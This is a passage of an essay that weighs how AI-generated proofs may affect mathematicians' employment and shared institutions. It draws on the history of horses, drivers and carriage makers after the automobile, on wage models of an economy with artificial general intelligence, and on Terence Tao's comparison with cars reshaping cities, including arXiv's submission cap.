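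Barak notes that Archimedes advised a king, Galileo had the Medici family as patrons and Pierre de Fermat practised law. States began to pay scientists for pure research only from the 17th century. Barak infers that the way mathematicians earn their living can change again, and he expects teaching to matter as much as ever. This history makes it likely that there will still be mathematicians, but it gives less reason to expect that many will be paid for research, since very few were for most of that period.

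Barak also answers the objection that pure mathematics is useless. In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or was likely to for many years. Number theory is now the basis of public-key cryptography, which protects messages between people who have never met to agree on a key. Barak argues that such uses are so hard to foresee and take so long to appear that nobody will be able to check in the near future whether AI working alone would be as fruitful as a community of curious people. Barak therefore thinks it would be unwise to replace them on a guess.

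This is a good reason for a government to be cautious, but a much weaker one for a university under financial pressure. If a department closed half its research posts in 2027, the university would save the salaries that year, but it might take decades to tell whether a useful idea had failed to appear.

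## Horses, drivers and carriage makers after the automobile

Horses, unlike chess players, did essential work. They supplied most of the power on American farms and pulled most of the vehicles in American cities. Engines took over nearly all of that work in about fifty years.

The car affected horses, drivers and carriage makers differently. Farmers stopped breeding horses because they no longer needed them. Wagon and cab drivers lost that kind of work, but more people found jobs driving trucks, buses and taxis. A few carriage makers moved into the car business, but most closed. What happened to drivers offers mathematicians some reassurance, much more than what happened to horses.

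### Drivers, stable hands and blacksmiths

Chest of Books' *Population At Least 10 Years Of Age*, a copy of a table from the 1900 census, lists 538,933 draymen, hackmen and teamsters, who drove goods wagons and horse cabs. It also lists 64,929 hostlers, who looked after horses in stables, and 33,656 livery stable keepers, who rented horses out. By 1960, only about 22,000 people worked as teamsters, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The table below gives the bureau's figures, in thousands, for blacksmiths, many of whom shod horses, and for three new occupations. A dash means there is no separate figure.

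| Occupation | 1900 | 1930 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksmiths and forge workers | 220 | 136 | 33 |
| Bus, taxi and truck drivers | – | 972 | 2,019 |
| Car mechanics | – | – | 703 |
| Service station and parking attendants | – | 144 | 378 |

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930*, occupational figures from before 1910 are often only roughly comparable with later ones. But the changes here are much too large for new categories to explain.

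Driving also grew as a share of the workforce. Teamsters, draymen and hackmen made up about 1.9% of American workers in 1900, and drivers of motor vehicles about 3% in 1960. A truck driver can move far more goods in a day than a teamster could, so employment grew only because customers wanted much more transport once it was cheap, as they had wanted more cloth in the 19th century.

A teamster who switched to a truck no longer needed skill with animals, but already knew the customers, how to load goods and how to find the way. Finding the way lost much of its value as a skill only when satellite navigation arrived. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, founded in 1903, recruited truck drivers and kept its name. The census does not show how many teamsters made the switch, because it counts jobs and does not follow individuals. But a teamster who was 40 in 1900 was 70 by 1930, when there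 were nearly a million motor drivers, so most of those drivers must never have driven a wagon for a living.

Hostlers had fewer skills to carry over, because their work was caring for horses. Some livery stables became garages. Blacksmiths could repair metal parts, and some became mechanics, but they were also losing work to factories that made tools and hardware more cheaply. The number of blacksmiths rose to 238,000 in 1910 before it fell, so a blacksmith could not have foreseen the decline from the census alone.

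### Carriage makers

In 1909 the American carriage and wagon industry had about 5,500 establishments and 70,000 wage earners. The car industry already had more wage earners, about 76,000. Twenty years later carriage making had almost disappeared.

Studebaker, of South Bend, Indiana, had made wagons since 1852. It sold its first car, an electric, in 1902 and kept making wagons until about 1920, so it had income from wagons for nearly two decades while it learned the car business. William Durant and Dallas Dort ran one of the country's largest carriage companies in Flint, Michigan. Durant took control of the car maker Buick in 1904 and founded General Motors in 1908. Their carriage company stopped making carriages in 1917, and the car company that Dort had started closed in 1924.

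Carriage makers that started building cars could still fail. The Columbus Buggy Company in Ohio, once among the largest buggy makers in the world, also built cars and went bankrupt in 1913. Most carriage firms were small workshops that could not have afforded a car factory.

Carriage makers' skills were useful in the car industry for a while, because early car bodies had wooden frames and needed joiners, upholsterers and painters much as carriages did. The Fisher brothers, who came from a family of Ohio carriage builders, set up a company that made bodies for General Motors. But engines and gearboxes needed machinists, and few carriage makers had that training.

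Then the car industry changed its methods. Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913 and cut the time to assemble a chassis from about twelve hours to an hour and a half. Steel bodies gradually replaced wooden ones, and in the 1920s quick-drying lacquer shortened a paint job from weeks to days. The number of semi-skilled machine operators and similar workers in motor vehicle factories rose from 21,000 in 1910 to 371,000 in 1950, by the census bureau's count, and many of them could learn the job within days. A carriage painter who moved to a car factory in 1908 therefore had a skill that stayed valuable for perhaps fifteen years. Mathematicians who move into whichever part of the work AI currently does worst could likewise find that their skills lose value as AI improves.

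### How many jobs the car created

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, estimated in 2017 that the car created about 7.5 million American jobs and destroyed about 600,000 between 1910 and 1950, a net gain of 6.9 million. It used industry-wide employment figures to count the jobs in making cars, supplying the materials, selling and repairing vehicles, and using them, as in trucking. It then subtracted the jobs lost in older trades such as carriage and harness making.

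The estimate measures how much work came to involve cars, but not how many more people had jobs because of them. The American labour force grew by nearly 22 million between 1910 and 1950, and many people in car-related work would otherwise have found other jobs. It is also hard to say how much of a job in a steel mill or a roadside hotel should be attributed to cars.

McKinsey's estimate of lost jobs looks low. Teamsters, hostlers and livery stable keepers alone numbered about 637,000 in 1900, and nearly all of those jobs had disappeared by 1960. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because they cover different periods and a firm that replaced a wagon with a truck may have kept its driver. Even if the true loss was twice McKinsey's estimate, the gain would still be large.

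The tractor makes a bigger difference to the total number of jobs. It used the same kind of engine as the automobile and also replaced horses. The number of American farmers and farm workers fell from about 11.5 million in 1910 to 7 million in 1950. Tractors caused only part of this decline, since fertiliser and better seed also raised output, and factory wages drew people away from farms. But a count that includes the truck-driving jobs the engine created should also subtract some of the lost farm jobs.

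### The horses

Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives the number of horses and mules as 21.5 million in 1900, 26.5 million in 1915 (the highest figure in the series) and 3.1 million in 1960, 88% below the peak.

The car was not the main cause of the decline in horses. Roberts's *Appendix IV Number And Value Of Horses* reports that 86.8% of American horses in 1900 were on farms and ranges, where they later competed with the tractor. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that the number of tractors grew from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered horses and mules.

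Tractors replaced horses and mules on farms because they were cheaper. Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, cites a 1943 study in which tractors cut operating expenses per acre by up to half compared with mules on some jobs. Horses and mules lasted longest in the South, on small cotton and tobacco farms that could not use a tractor enough to pay for it. Even there, they did little work. About two-thirds of the farms that worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

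Horses can live for more than twenty years, so much of the decline came from farmers breeding fewer foals. Horses were also slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. Between 1948 and 1958, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for this purpose averaged about 40% of the yearly drop in their population on farms, compared with 6% in 1940.

Horse numbers later partly recovered because people kept horses for recreation. An industry survey put the total at 9.2 million in 2003, though Kilby also cites surveys from around 2000 with totals nearer 5 million. The official figure for 1960 left out many riding horses, so the low point was probably somewhat higher than that figure suggests. Riding, which riders pay for themselves, has kept far more horses in existence than mental arithmetic has kept professional calculators in work.

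### Leontief's argument

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won a Nobel Prize in 1973, thought that machines might displace human workers as they had displaced horses on farms. In a passage that Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, Leontief argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that human labour would therefore lose its place as the most important factor of production. He also rejected the idea that displaced workers will always be able to find jobs in another industry.

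Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used horses to criticize output per worker, a common measure of success. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tons of grain every year while tractors reduce its horses from 100 to 10. Output per horse rises from 10 tons to 100, even though the remaining horses work no harder than before. Theorems per mathematician could likewise rise if AI reduced the number of mathematicians.

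So far Leontief has been wrong about unemployment. The American rate was above 10% when he wrote in 1982, but fell to 5.5% or lower several times in the following decades (Conversable Economist, 2016). Technology did harm by disrupting particular workers' jobs and making wages more unequal. His condition about specific instructions explains why his prediction was early, since most computers of the time could only follow written rules.

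In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee, two management researchers at MIT, restated the argument that machines could replace human workers as they had replaced horses, and then tried to answer it. They begin by noting that the number of American horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced stagecoaches. An observer in 1900 could have dismissed worries about the future of horses as a fallacy. This part of the argument is sound, and it weakens every forecast that rests only on the fact that people have always found new work.

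The argument also holds only if a machine can do nearly everything the worker is useful for. Horses still had plenty of work after the railways came, because trains could not deliver to a shop or pull a plough, but trucks and tractors could. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought no machine could yet replace people in this way. No robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy, and people were still better at coming up with useful new ideas in most fields. They thought machines were unlikely to take over from human labour within a decade, and they were right. But people's advantage in ideas has since shrunk a great deal in mathematics, and mathematicians' jobs don't depend on physical skills like clearing tables.

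The cost of keeping horses finally ended their widespread use. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) describes the marginal horse as no longer worth its feed and care. Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to keep. If it does $150 worth of work, a farmer will want another one. But if a tractor can do that work for $60, the horse's work is worth only $60, and the farmer will not replace the horse when it dies.

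The horse analogy does not apply directly to people, because nobody owns them or decides how many there should be. A person whose work is worth less than the cost of living still needs to eat. Research posts are more like horses, because a department compares the value of a post with its cost each time somebody retires. Departments can shrink a profession by leaving posts empty.

### Wants, services, property and votes

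Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject the argument, common among economists, that there will always be more work because human wants have no limit. Americans' demand for transport grew enormously in the 20th century, but engines met it instead of horses. Similarly, a limitless demand for theorems would not help mathematicians if computers could supply all of them.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on people's wish to deal with other people. Audiences want human actors and athletes, and good teachers and therapists form bonds with the people they help. Horses had a little of this appeal too, which is why people still ride them. The reply is persuasive for mathematicians who teach well, but much less so for those who work alone on proofs. It also leaves open how many such jobs there will be, and what they will pay if everyone who loses other work competes for them.

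Unlike horses, people can also own property, so in principle they could live on the income from machines they own. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has owned very little in every known society, generally not much more than 5% of total wealth. They give Alaska's Permanent Fund as an example of a remedy. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. A much larger fund could support people who have no work, but it would not give them back their occupation.

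Voters could force such a change, and Alaskans approved their fund by two to one. Voters could also restrict machines that destroy jobs, and people can revolt. Horses had no such powers, so there is good reason to doubt that a whole society would let its workers starve. But these powers protect a small occupation much less, because voters who want income support for everybody may have no view on how many people a university should employ to study topology.

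### Comparative advantage with numbers

Many economists give another reply, based on David Ricardo's 1817 work on trade. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do that task than anyone else would. Even a country that is worse at making everything can gain from trade by specialising where it has a comparative advantage. By the same logic, people would still have something useful to do even if computers were better at every task.

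Suppose that computers and mathematicians can both prove theorems and give lessons, at the rates in the table.

| Producer | Proofs | Or lessons | Proofs given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, one hour | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Mathematician, one day | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The computer is far better at both proving theorems and teaching, but in the time it takes to give a lesson it could prove two theorems, while the mathematician could prove only half of one. Suppose ten computer hours and ten mathematician days are available, and students need 20 lessons. If the computers teach, they spend two hours on lessons and prove 160 theorems in the other eight, while the mathematicians prove ten, for a total of 170. If the mathematicians give all 20 lessons, the computers can prove 200 theorems. Society gets 30 more proofs by leaving the teaching to mathematicians, so there is work for them.

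If computer time costs $1,000 an hour, the mathematician will earn between $50 and $200 a day. Nobody will pay more than $200 for the mathematician's two daily lessons, because a computer could give them in 12 minutes. The wage won't fall below $50, because the mathematician could instead prove one theorem a day and sell it for that much, the price of three minutes of computer time.

Now suppose companies build so many computers that an hour of computer time costs $50. The table has not changed, and mathematicians still have a comparative advantage in teaching. But their daily wage falls to between $2.50 and $10, which is too little to live on if food and rent cost $100 a day.

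In 1956, the remaining farm horses were still useful for light work such as planting, and horse-drawn planters covered about 12% of the land sown by corn and cotton planters. But farmers had to feed a horse all year, even if it worked for only ten days.

### Wages when computers can do everything

How far wages would fall depends on why computing gets cheaper and what else is scarce. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo examines this in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), using a model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means knowing how to do every kind of work with computers. He also assumes that total computing power, or compute, grows without limit.

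In the model, each kind of work takes a fixed amount of compute to replicate once the technology has matured. A worker does best by specialising in the task that saves the most compute. In the long run the wage is at most

W = A × C,

where C is the compute needed to replicate that task and A is the value of what one unit of compute can produce. Workers whose best task computers also do earn exactly this amount. Those whose best task is left to people earn less, because computers would take it over if it paid more.

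Suppose that a unit of compute produces $2 worth of output and that a computer would need 100 units a day to do a worker's best task. The worker then earns $200 a day, and 1,000 such workers are equivalent to 100,000 units of compute. If the economy also has a million units of actual compute, labour receives about 9% of all income. If compute grows to a billion units, the wage stays at $200, but labour's share falls to about 0.01% and nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computers.

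Restrepo's conclusion about wages is therefore less alarming than my earlier example suggests. In the model, the value of a unit of compute falls at first but levels off above zero, because there is always something useful to do with it. Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so their labour must be worth at least that much to the rest of the economy.

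This guarantee has gaps that matter to mathematicians. It covers total wages, so one group's pay can collapse if another's rises. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if workers in the separate zone must compete with the AGI economy for other inputs, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy. Horses faced this kind of competition for land. Around 1915, feeding them took roughly a quarter of American cropland, and farmers who switched to tractors could use that land to grow food for people.

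Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), get a more pessimistic result from a model that includes other capital as well as labour. They rank tasks by how much computation each needs. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, people may always have some work that machines cannot yet do, and wages can keep rising. If there is a limit, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. These models cannot establish whether there is a limit, but they show that comparative advantage alone does not determine what happens to wages.

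Mathematicians may do worse than most workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption that all kinds of work cost about the same to automate. Moravec's paradox is that mathematics and logic are relatively easy for computers, while things people do without thinking, such as seeing and moving, need a great deal of computation. If physical work is expensive enough to replicate, people keep doing it and labour keeps a positive share of income, which would protect a plumber's wage better than a number theorist's.

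Leech and colleagues' upper estimate of the computing cost is $1,000 per result in OpenAI's October release. By Restrepo's rule, someone who proved three comparable theorems a year could earn no more than roughly $3,000 a year for them. The limit does not apply to theorems that AI cannot yet prove or to the mathematician's other work, so a normal academic salary would have to come from those.

Restrepo describes two ways the change could happen. If compute is scarce, employers automate each task slowly, as it becomes affordable, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but no one knows how to automate a task, employers can automate it as soon as someone discovers how. In that case, workers with a scarce skill earn a premium until the last of their tasks is automated, and then their pay drops suddenly. Mathematics in 2026 looks more like the second case, because AI proofs were cheap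 almost as soon as they were possible.

Some work might not be automated because it is not important enough. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. He expects computers to take over all the bottlenecks, which include energy production and science, but thinks people may keep some supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo presents it only as a possibility for "much of today's work".

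Pure mathematics could be either essential or supplementary. If it is essential to science, computers will do it, and mathematicians who continue will earn the cost of the computing their work saves. If it is supplementary, universities may leave it to people, but at wages too low to make automating it worthwhile. Restrepo suspects that academic economics, his own field, is supplementary.

Restrepo is also sceptical of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's appeal to the human touch. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI with the skills of the world's best therapists were always available. Many people seeking treatment probably wouldn't. The human touch would protect mathematicians' jobs only if students or funders cared as much about who explains a proof as chess fans care about who is playing.

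### People who cared about transport

Schreiber writes that when the steam engine arrived, people who were "strictly into the horse part" of carriages went out of business, while those who cared about transport got an enormous boost. He expects AI to have the same effect in mathematics.

Schreiber's description fits the car and the tractor much better than the steam engine. Railways ruined stagecoach companies that ran along the same routes, but horses still had to carry passengers and freight to and from the station, and the horse population grew for as long as steam was their main rival. People in the horse trade benefited from the steam engine for most of the 19th century.

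The history of the carriage makers only partly supports his argument. Studebaker and Durant prospered for a time because they were willing to sell any vehicle people wanted. The Columbus Buggy Company was also willing, but it failed. Durant lost control of General Motors twice, went bankrupt in 1936 and later ran a bowling alley in Flint. To stay in business, a carriage maker had to care more about transport than about horses, but that was far from enough.

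Schreiber also wrote in July 2026, when he could say that he had never heard of the conjectures AI was solving and that the deep structural problems remained open. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were solved within the next four months. He may have been thinking more of building theories than of proving famous conjectures, and his case is stronger there. He compares AI to a power drill, which cannot build a garage by itself. The comparison also fits early cars, because they all needed drivers, which is why two million people could earn a living in 1960 by driving buses, taxis and trucks.

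A mathematician who cares more about the answers than about finding them unaided may therefore be right to welcome AI. But most of the people who gained from better transport were passengers, who paid to travel rather than earning a living from it.

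## Cars and cities: how a faster method can damage shared institutions

The car also changed life for people who never drove one, because they had to share their streets with it. In March 2026 Terence Tao compared this to what AI was doing to mathematics. Universities rely on journals and other shared institutions to decide whom to hire, so damage to those institutions would eventually affect jobs too, though his comparison is not a forecast of how many mathematicians will have them.

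### Tao's comparison

Tao made the comparison in a thread of five social media posts. In the first, he describes the streets before cars as narrow and suited to people, horses and carriages. Cars, buses and trams were faster, but they clogged these streets and crowded out pedestrians. Cities then built roads and railways for vehicles alone. These let people travel long distances quickly, but they also led to sprawl, traffic jams, pollution and the loss of walkable neighbourhoods. Neither better cars nor bulldozing the old streets solved these problems. Drivers and pedestrians could share a city only with planning and traffic rules.

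The rest of the thread applies this history to mathematics. The table is based on the summary in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

| In a city | In mathematics |
|---|---|
| Old streets | Journals, conferences, mentoring and citations |
| Walking | Finding a proof without AI |
| What people gain by walking | Expertise, a map of the surrounding mathematics, new research directions and instructive dead ends |
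| Cars | AI-assisted proofs |
| Roads for vehicles only | Challenges and proof libraries designed for machines |
| Urban planning | A new discipline of "AI planning" |

A mathematician who spends a year on a proof tries several approaches that fail, learns why, and may find a better question. An AI system can get from the hypothesis to the result without anyone learning these things. In an online discussion a few months earlier, Tao (2025) conceded that most of this extra value goes to the researchers, as skill and experience. Readers get some of it through small choices, such as the order in which a paper introduces the parts of an argument.

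Journals expect authors to explain how they reached a proof, and AI-assisted proofs mostly lack that explanation. AI companies could train their models to write papers that journals would accept, but Tao compares this to refitting cars for streets designed for people. He would rather build the equivalent of separate roads for AI. For example, mathematicians could set large challenges and let a program such as Lean check the answers, or machines could fill a library with rough proofs for people to improve.

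Tao had already run a project of this kind, which he described in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a keynote he gave at Stanford in the spring. He listed more than 4,000 laws of algebra, such as the commutative law (a × b = b × a), and asked which ones imply which others. This gave 22 million questions, most of which a graduate student could have answered in about an hour each. Volunteers settled all of them within three months. Older theorem-proving programs did about 95% of the work, and only about 100 questions were hard enough to need people. An advanced AI model could also have answered nearly all 22 million, but at half an hour per question it would have needed 11 million hours. No journal had to referee the results, so the project did not add to the load on the existing peer-review system.

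### How American streets came to belong to cars

The historian Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) gives a harsher account of American cities in the early motor age. At first, people treated the street as a public place. They crossed where they liked, children played there, and the public usually blamed the driver when a car hit somebody. Motor vehicles killed about 4,200 Americans in 1913 and more than 30,000 in 1930. They killed over 200,000 in the 1920s, and in cities most of the dead were pedestrians.

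In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against it, and voters rejected it. Motoring groups then set out to change whom the public blamed for accidents. They spread the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed the street in the wrong place. A "jay" was an ignorant person from the country.

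In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that restricted where pedestrians could cross. Paul Hoffman, who sold Studebaker cars, headed the commission behind it. The code became the basis for a model ordinance that many other cities copied.

In Tao's account, cities realised late that they needed traffic rules, which were a way for drivers and pedestrians to coexist. In Norton's history, the rules came fairly early and moved pedestrians aside to make way for cars. Many of the measures that gave streets back to pedestrians came decades later. Copenhagen, for example, closed its main shopping street to cars in 1962.

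Tao's point about building more roads has better support. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that when an American metropolitan area gained 10% more interstate highway, driving on its interstates rose by about 10%, so the new road did not relieve congestion. The same could happen if journals recruited more referees, since quicker decisions would encourage authors to submit more papers.

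### More papers than people can read

By the spring of 2026, a traffic jam of claimed solutions had already formed on a website that collects about 1,000 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The site, which welcomes some kinds of AI contribution, used to have one or two claimed solutions waiting for assessment, but Tao reported that the number had suddenly risen to nearly twenty. In his keynote, he quoted a typical message in which the sender said they had used an AI model to solve a problem, had no time to check the details and would be grateful if somebody else did.

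Tao calls this an incentive gap. The sender has claimed the credit for being first, and whoever checks and explains the proof will get very little credit. One of the correct solutions, about ten pages long, included a full proof of Mertens's theorem, a standard 19th-century result, without naming it. A human author would have cited the theorem in a few words. Readers had to work out that this part was not new.

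MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, has much stricter rules on AI. It has avoided the traffic jam but gets few contributions from AI. The two sites also differ in other ways. For example, a list of named open problems is an obvious target for anyone testing a model.

Tao also argues that better cars can reduce the number of people a road system carries. AI could have a similar effect on a journal. Suppose the journal's referees can read 100 papers a month. Authors used to send 80, of which 40 deserved publication, and the referees found all 40. With AI, authors send 400, of which 60 deserve publication. If the referees read 100 of these at random, they will find about 15. If a proof checker first removes 200 papers with errors, they will find about 30, which is still fewer than before. In practice, editors would probably start with authors they had heard of, which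 would be hard on newcomers.

The best figures on crowding come from arXiv, a website where mathematicians and other scientists post papers before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission belongs there. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The site also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month.

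These totals cover every subject on the site, and mathematics may have grown more slowly. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi, 2026). But the crowding has the effect Tao describes. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that good papers can wait days or weeks because a fairly small proportion of authors send in many low-quality ones.

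On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three active at a time. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. In the previous year it had stopped accepting review articles in computer science, begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and threatened to ban people for a year if they submitted careless AI-generated work.

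Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, about 4% more than in September. A limit of two only affects people who would have sent three or more, so it can't stop growth from more people submitting. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the physics blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting. One month is too short to judge the policy, and October's total might have been higher without it.

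Avasthi objects that arXiv's cap on papers ties the pace of science to the free time of its volunteer moderators. With AI and automated laboratories, a scientist may now get from one question to the next in days, and the cap delays good work along with bad. This criticism is fair, since the rule ignores quality, but removing the cap would not give the moderators more time.

### How Thurston emptied a field

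Fast proofs can damage a field even without a flood of papers. The American mathematician William Thurston did this alone in the 1970s, without a computer and with fairly few papers. He worked on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book, except that the layers may curve and spiral. According to Understanding AI, he quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems, and other mathematicians left the subject.

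Thurston told the story himself in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of foliations because Thurston was cleaning it out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped choosing the subject, and he soon moved on too.

Understanding AI overstates the decline when it writes that the subfield died. Thurston thought that many interesting questions were still within reach when people left, and in the 1980s David Gabai used foliations to solve important problems about three-dimensional spaces.

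Thurston gave two reasons for this. First, his papers were hard to follow for readers who didn't already share his background, so few people could learn to think as he did. Second, he had assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, but found that they wanted to understand the subject for themselves. They also needed to prove theorems of their own to get credit, and he was proving them first.

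If poor explanation was the main cause, AI could avoid the damage by explaining its proofs well. Tao expects AI to get better at this but sees a danger in too much polish. A human author usually slows down at the hard steps, perhaps with an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to pay attention. As a young man, Tao struggled angrily through the papers of the Belgian mathematician Jean Bourgain, but he gradually learned how Bourgain thought and began looking for more of his work. Readers might learn less from an AI proof that makes every step seem equally easy.

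Better explanations would not relieve the shortage of credit. When Thurston later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time on lectures, notes and explaining his way of thinking. He also delayed publishing proofs of theorems he knew how to prove, so that other people could get the credit for them. The field grew. To copy him, an AI company would have to hold back results, but OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of problems on one day in October.

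Understanding AI quotes the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who fears that nearly all of mathematics could end up like subjects that survive only in old papers nobody reads. The literature would be far larger, but no community of experts would understand it.

### When AI solves the problems that guide a field

Hugo Duminil-Copin complains that AI destroys the problems that guide a field. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. Ten months later he said AI had annihilated his field.

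A project that Tao described at Stanford shows how a problem can guide people. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. The number 70 million wasn't special, and Zhang had not tried to lower it. Mathematicians then worked together online to do so, each improving one part of the argument, and after about a year they reached 246. They worked in public, so graduate students could watch experts try ideas that failed, which published papers rarely show.

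If a machine had found the bound of 246 on the first day, mathematicians would have known the same fact, but this group would have had little reason to form. Some of its members might have gathered around another problem, since nobody had yet shown that the gap can be reduced to 2, as mathematicians expect. Duminil-Copin's complaint is most serious if AI solves the next problem just as quickly, before anyone has learned much from the last one.

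A solved problem can still be worth working on. At Stanford, an audience member brought up Szemerédi's theorem, a result about evenly spaced numbers. Its first proof was complicated and opaque, and mathematicians celebrated the clearer ones that followed. Tao agreed that an incomprehensible AI proof could also inspire better ones, and said that this was beginning to happen. But if AI produces 100 results as important as Szemerédi's, only one or two people may be able to find clearer proofs for any of them.

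### Who would write the traffic rules

A car in 1925 had a driver, whom the police could stop and a court could fine. Someone who submits an AI proof may have no idea how the proof works, which makes them more like a passenger. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. This rule would make authors more like drivers. It would also slow publication to the speed at which people can learn proofs, and keep some true and useful theorems out of journals until somebody understood them.

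Tao would also let software reject submissions that lack verification or proper attribution, just as journals already use it to detect plagiarism, but he doesn't think software can replace human referees. In the keynote, he proposed dividing mathematics into areas with unrestricted AI, areas with some AI and "pedestrian only" areas.

A city council can create a pedestrian zone by passing a law, but nobody has that power over mathematics. arXiv decides what it will post, each journal has its own editors, and universities decide what to reward. The Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, contains 23 recommendations on AI and mathematics, including that authors disclose the tools they use. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it but cannot make a journal or an AI company follow it. *Proofs and Prompts* (October 2026), by the organisers of the Harvard summit, lists coordinated action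 and cooperation with AI companies among the themes of the summit's five working groups.

Mathematicians follow some rules without an authority to enforce them. They credit whoever proved a theorem first, though no law requires it, and they run many of their own journals. The harder problem is that they may want different rules. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) sees a consensus emerging on the editorial boards he belongs to that journals should judge papers mainly by the quality of the mathematics. Under that policy, a good AI-written paper would compete with all other papers for space in a journal. Some mathematicians, however, want departments to reserve posts for people who avoid AI.

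AI companies also depend less on mathematicians' institutions than car makers did on streets. Few people would have bought cars that no city allowed, but OpenAI did not have to wait for a journal to release its proofs. Journals and departments can decide how much such a proof counts in a career, but they can't stop a company from solving the problem and removing the reason to work on it. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes Tao's call for mathematicians to set the rules themselves rather than leave them to "external actors". The history of Los Angeles suggests that they should start soon, because the car industry helped write the rules there before most Americans owned a car.

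### Whether anyone still wants walkers

Tao's comparison assumes that a city should have room for pedestrians. This is easy to accept because pedestrians live and vote there, and even drivers have to walk from where they park. But most taxpayers never read a proof, so mathematicians have to persuade them that it matters whether people can still find proofs themselves.

*What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) warns that other disciplines may turn to AI for the guidance they now seek from mathematics. An engineer who can get a reliable answer from a model has little reason to ask a mathematician. Tao's answer, in the Simons Foundation's report of his July lecture, is that engineers and physicists use textbooks, not the latest research papers. Mathematicians spend years turning a new result into textbook material, and he thinks mathematics becomes most useful only after that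 work is done. AI companies benefited from the same work, because their models learned from those textbooks.

This is a good argument that human understanding was useful in the past, but engineers may not need it in the future if AI learns to write the textbooks or to answer their questions directly. Tao thinks this stage is the hardest for AI to speed up, because it depends on broad agreement among mathematicians. But engineers may be content with a method that works, even if mathematicians haven't agreed on how best to explain it.

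Pedestrian zones can also fail. Kalamazoo, Michigan, closed part of its main shopping street to cars in 1959, and about 200 American towns and cities later did something similar. Shoppers were already leaving for suburban malls with free parking, and most of these streets eventually reopened to traffic, including part of Kalamazoo's in 1998. Those that lasted were often in university towns or places with many tourists, where many people already had a reason to come on foot. Universities could likewise reserve posts for unaided mathematics, but they would need students or funders willing to keep paying for those posts.

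## What happened to displaced workers and to those who came after them

Many mathematicians could lose out even if universities keep as many mathematics posts as they have now. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people. A machine could put 60 out of work while employers hire 60 others with different skills. That would hurt incumbents, the people already in the occupation when the machine arrives. Or all 100 could keep their jobs while employers stop hiring, which would hurt entrants, the people who would have joined later. Either way, the number of people employed might hardly change for several years.

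Census totals seldom show whether a change harmed the workers it displaced or those who came after them. Telephone operators are a rare case where the effects can be separated, because two economists traced thousands of individual women from one census to the next.

### A job that disappeared one city at a time

In 1920 a telephone call needed an operator, who connected two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that about 2% of American women in paid work were operators. The share was 4% among young white women born in the United States, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so perhaps one in seven women of that background born around 1900 did the job at some point.

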